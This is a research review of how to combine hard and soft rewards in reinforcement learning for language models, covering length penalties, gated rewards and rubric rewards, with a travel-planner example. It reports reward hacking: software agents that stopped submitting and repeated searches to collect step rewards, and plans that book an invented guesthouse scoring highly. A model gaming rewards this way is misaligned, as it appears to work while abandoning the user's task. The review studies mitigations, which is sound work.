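| Training | Accuracy, weight 1 (%) | Too long, weight 1 (%) | Accuracy, weight 0.25 (%) | Too long, weight 0.25 (%) |
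|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, added | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, conditional | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.6 | 20.2 |
| GDPO, added | 68.8 | 0.2 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| GDPO, conditional | 70.4 | 4.9 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

When the rewards were added together, lowering the weight had little effect. With GDPO, cutting it to a quarter raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while making the reward conditional at full weight raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Weights of 0.5 and 0.75 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and not always in the expected direction. Under the conditional reward, lowering the weight steadily increased that share, so a designer could use the weight to adjust the balance between accuracy and length.

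The training curves suggest why. When the rewards were added together, a smaller model reached almost the full brevity score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Brevity is easy to learn, and when every answer in a group is wrong, no correctness reward offsets the push towards shorter answers. GDPO keeps the chosen weight on brevity in such groups, but lowering that weight may only slow the push.

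With conditional rewards, however, every gain in accuracy came with more overlong answers, and with GRPO at full weight, overlong answers became twelve times as common without any gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that loosening the limit does not improve GRPO's answers, but this holds only at full weight. At weights of 0.75 and below, the conditional reward raised GRPO's accuracy by about 2 points. They did not test weights below 0.25 when adding the rewards together, so a weight of 0.05 might have produced a similar balance between accuracy and length.

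The results are also uncertain. The largest gain from conditioning with GDPO was on AIME, from 53.1% to 57.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to solving between one and two more. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for mathematics.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* provides further evidence against adding rewards together, since an added length reward lowered the task reward at every weight tried. It also shows that a conditional penalty can do harm. Two versions of a length penalty that applied only to correct answers kept accuracy on AIME at about 41%, the same as ordinary GRPO, but on MATH500, an easier test, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0% and 60.5%. The paper attributes the drop to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easy problems. Limiting the penalty to correct answers cannot remove that bias in groups where every answer is correct.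 Similarly, the driving planner's gate may not have stopped it from learning to drive too fast.

### An unconditional reward for code that runs

On programming problems, Liu and colleagues mainly rewarded a program for the share of test cases it passed. Every version also included a brevity reward, which a program earned only if it passed all the tests. Some versions added a point for any program that ran without an error, whether or not it solved the problem. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a second easy reward without a condition, but it does not compare conditional and unconditional brevity rewards.

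With GDPO, the extra point cut the share of programs with errors from 19.6% to 12.8% on average across four benchmarks. The share of test cases passed fell from 63.4% to 62.0%, with the largest drop, 3.3 points, on one of the hardest benchmarks. With GRPO, the share of test cases passed rose slightly, from 60.9% to 61.9%. An unconditional reward is therefore not always harmful, perhaps because a program has to run before it can pass any test case. A shorter route, by contrast, does not help make an itinerary feasible.

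The conditional reward is easy to apply to itineraries. With GDPO and added rewards, Plan C, which books the invented guesthouse, had the highest advantage of the four Myrtle Beach plans. If the soft score counted only for feasible plans, Plans A to D would get advantages of 0.74, 1.13, −0.63 and −1.23 before the rescaling across the batch. Plan B, the better of the two feasible plans, would rank first, followed by Plan A, and Plan C would rank above Plan D because it has fewer violations. Feasible plans rank above infeasible ones in any group with non-negative soft scores, because they do at least as well on the soft term and strictly better on the hard one.

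The benefit may not be as large in planning. The mathematics model already solved about two thirds of the test problems, so it often met the condition for the brevity reward. A planner that rarely writes a feasible itinerary would seldom earn the soft reward, though it could still learn from the partial credit. Brevity was also scored as yes or no against a fixed limit, whereas a continuous route score would keep rewarding small improvements after every plan in the group was feasible.

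### Software agents that stopped finishing their work

A reward for individual steps can also compete with the final goal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix faults in software. It had up to 15 turns to run commands, edit files, search the web and submit its changes, known as a patch. The outcome reward was

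$$R_{\text{outcome}}=\begin{cases}-2 & \text{if the agent never submits}\\ -1 & \text{if it submits an empty patch}\\ 0 & \text{if the patch fails the tests}\\ 10 & \text{if the patch passes}\end{cases}$$

In each turn, the agent could also earn 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a tool call that worked and up to 0.2 for its choice of tool. If the total is the sum over all turns, an agent that spends 15 turns on harmless commands and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while an agent that submits a faulty patch on its fifth turn earns only 2. A faulty patch earns more than never submitting only if the agent submits it after the tenth turn.

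The agent trained on this sum did stop submitting. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A task counts as completed if the agent submitted anything, and as modified if the agent changed the code before submitting.

| Training | Completed (%) | Modified (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Direct sum, 25 steps | 19.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
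| Direct sum, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

When agents were trained on the direct sum of the rewards, the total reward rose throughout training while the outcome reward fell. Some agents repeated the same text search until they ran out of turns.

The remedy, Gated Reward Accumulation, counts the step rewards only if the outcome reaches a threshold. In the main experiment, the agent had to submit a non-empty patch to reach it. Sun and colleagues say the step rewards also count for a faulty patch, which scores exactly 0, although the printed formula, read literally, would withhold them. With this rule, never submitting earns −2, and the faulty patch from the fifth turn still earns 2.

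The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent solved only one problem in 500 both before and after training. The highest completion rate, 93.8%, and the highest modification rate, 23.8%, come from different points in training. After 75 steps, the agent submitted an empty patch in about 71% of tasks, up from 28% before reinforcement learning. Most of the rise in completion therefore came from the agent moving from a reward of −2 to one of −1, which the outcome reward alone encourages. On 50 faults in the Linux kernel, completion rose from 22% to 86% and modification from 12% to 42%, but the agent solved none.

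Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold for counting the step rewards. When they counted them in every case, both rates eventually fell to zero. When they counted them only for solved problems, the rates improved more slowly than when they counted them for any submission. Under the stricter threshold, an agent that almost never solves a problem would have few step rewards counted.

A travel-planning agent that gets a bonus for every successful search could fail in the same way, by looking up flights until its turns run out. Counting the bonus only if the agent delivers an itinerary would remove that incentive, but the condition is weak because an itinerary with an invented hotel would meet it. The experiment provides less evidence about balancing feasibility and quality, because its step rewards measured conduct during the task instead of the quality of the result, and the agent succeeded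 too rarely to show a trade-off between feasibility and quality.

### Averaging hard and soft checks

A request for a piece of writing often sets several conditions, such as a machine-readable format, a limit on capital letters and the style of a particular author. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained models to meet such conditions with a plain average and no gate:

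$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

They call a condition hard if a script can check it and soft if checking it requires judgement. This differs from the distinction between feasibility and quality, because a user may insist on a certain style, which takes judgement to check. For a hard condition, r is 0 or 1. For a soft condition, r is the probability that the answer complies, as estimated by a small reward model.

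To train the reward model without human labels, Ren and colleagues had a language model answer each request with and without a given condition. They labelled the answer given with the condition as compliant and the other as non-compliant. The method's curriculum, which is its planner-like part, starts with one condition per request and works up to five.

Like any weighted sum, this average can give a higher score to an answer that breaks a hard condition but has better soft scores. The models still improved on tests where an answer counts only if it meets every condition.

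| Model | IFEval, before and after (%) | CFBench, before and after (%) | FollowBench, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 43.6, 65.2 | 22.0, 29.0 | 34.6, 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73.9, 78.9 | 47.0, 52.0 | 55.1, 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.8, 83.0 | 34.0, 40.0 | 53.8, 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 82.4, 85.0 | 59.0, 63.0 | 65.1, 66.8 |

Scripts can check every condition in IFEval, so the gains there show that averaging did not reduce compliance with the hard conditions. One likely reason is that hard and soft conditions seldom conflict in these tasks. A text can have both a valid format and a pleasant style, whereas in travel planning a better hotel may exceed the budget.

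Ablations on another 7-billion-parameter model support two of the design choices. The IFEval score fell from 71.7% to 67.5% when the reward model rather than scripts judged the hard conditions, and to 67.7% without the curriculum. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, also replaced the probabilities for soft conditions with yes-or-no verdicts, which lowered the score to 69.9%. The scripts and graded soft scores suit travel planning, and a curriculum could add a traveller's requirements one at a time. Neither paper compares the average with a gate.

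### All-or-nothing rewards for instructions

In a closer comparison, *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to meet lists of criteria, using a second language model to check its answers. One version received a reward only for meeting every criterion, another received a reward equal to the share of criteria it met, and a third received the average of those two rewards. The table shows the percentage of test answers that met every criterion.

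| Reward | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier turns | Developer's instructions | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the highest average, and the paper concludes that a stricter reward gives a stronger incentive to meet every criterion. The individual scores support this less clearly. The three scores for the mixed reward average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, which would place it below the reward for the share of criteria met. That share-based reward also did best on instructions from earlier turns, by 8 points, but left the model 11 points worse on complex requests than before training. Such a large reversal looks odd, and the first two figures in that row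 may be swapped.

Conditions here favoured the all-or-nothing reward. Before training, the model met every criterion in about half of its test answers, so most groups probably contained some successes. The test also applied the same standard as the reward. Successes can quickly become rare as constraints are added. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), the untrained model met every constraint in fewer than 10% of answers once a request had four of them, and TravelPlanner has thirteen checks.

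*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which each way of combining the checks into a reward has its own problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid it by dividing the criteria for image questions into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Average scores on 15 tests were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for correct final answers alone. The method also changed several other things, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the rule that sets the reward to zero.

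Its gate also depends on the other answers in the group. Before applying it, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores to enlarge small differences. Even if every answer scores above the threshold on two essential criteria, the worst answer on both gets 0.5 for each. This counts as partly meeting two criteria, which reduces its reward to zero. A nearly perfect answer can therefore receive no reward because the others were slightly better. Yes-or-no checks, such as whether a hotel exists, avoid this problem because stretching leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged.

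*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) keeps the strict standard but makes use of failed answers. It removes from the request any conditions that the answer failed to meet, which turns the answer into a success for an easier request. For a travel planner, a $1,500 itinerary that fails a $1,400 limit could become a correct answer to the same request without a budget. This works only for conditions that the traveller chose to set, because an itinerary with an invented hotel would be useless for any request.
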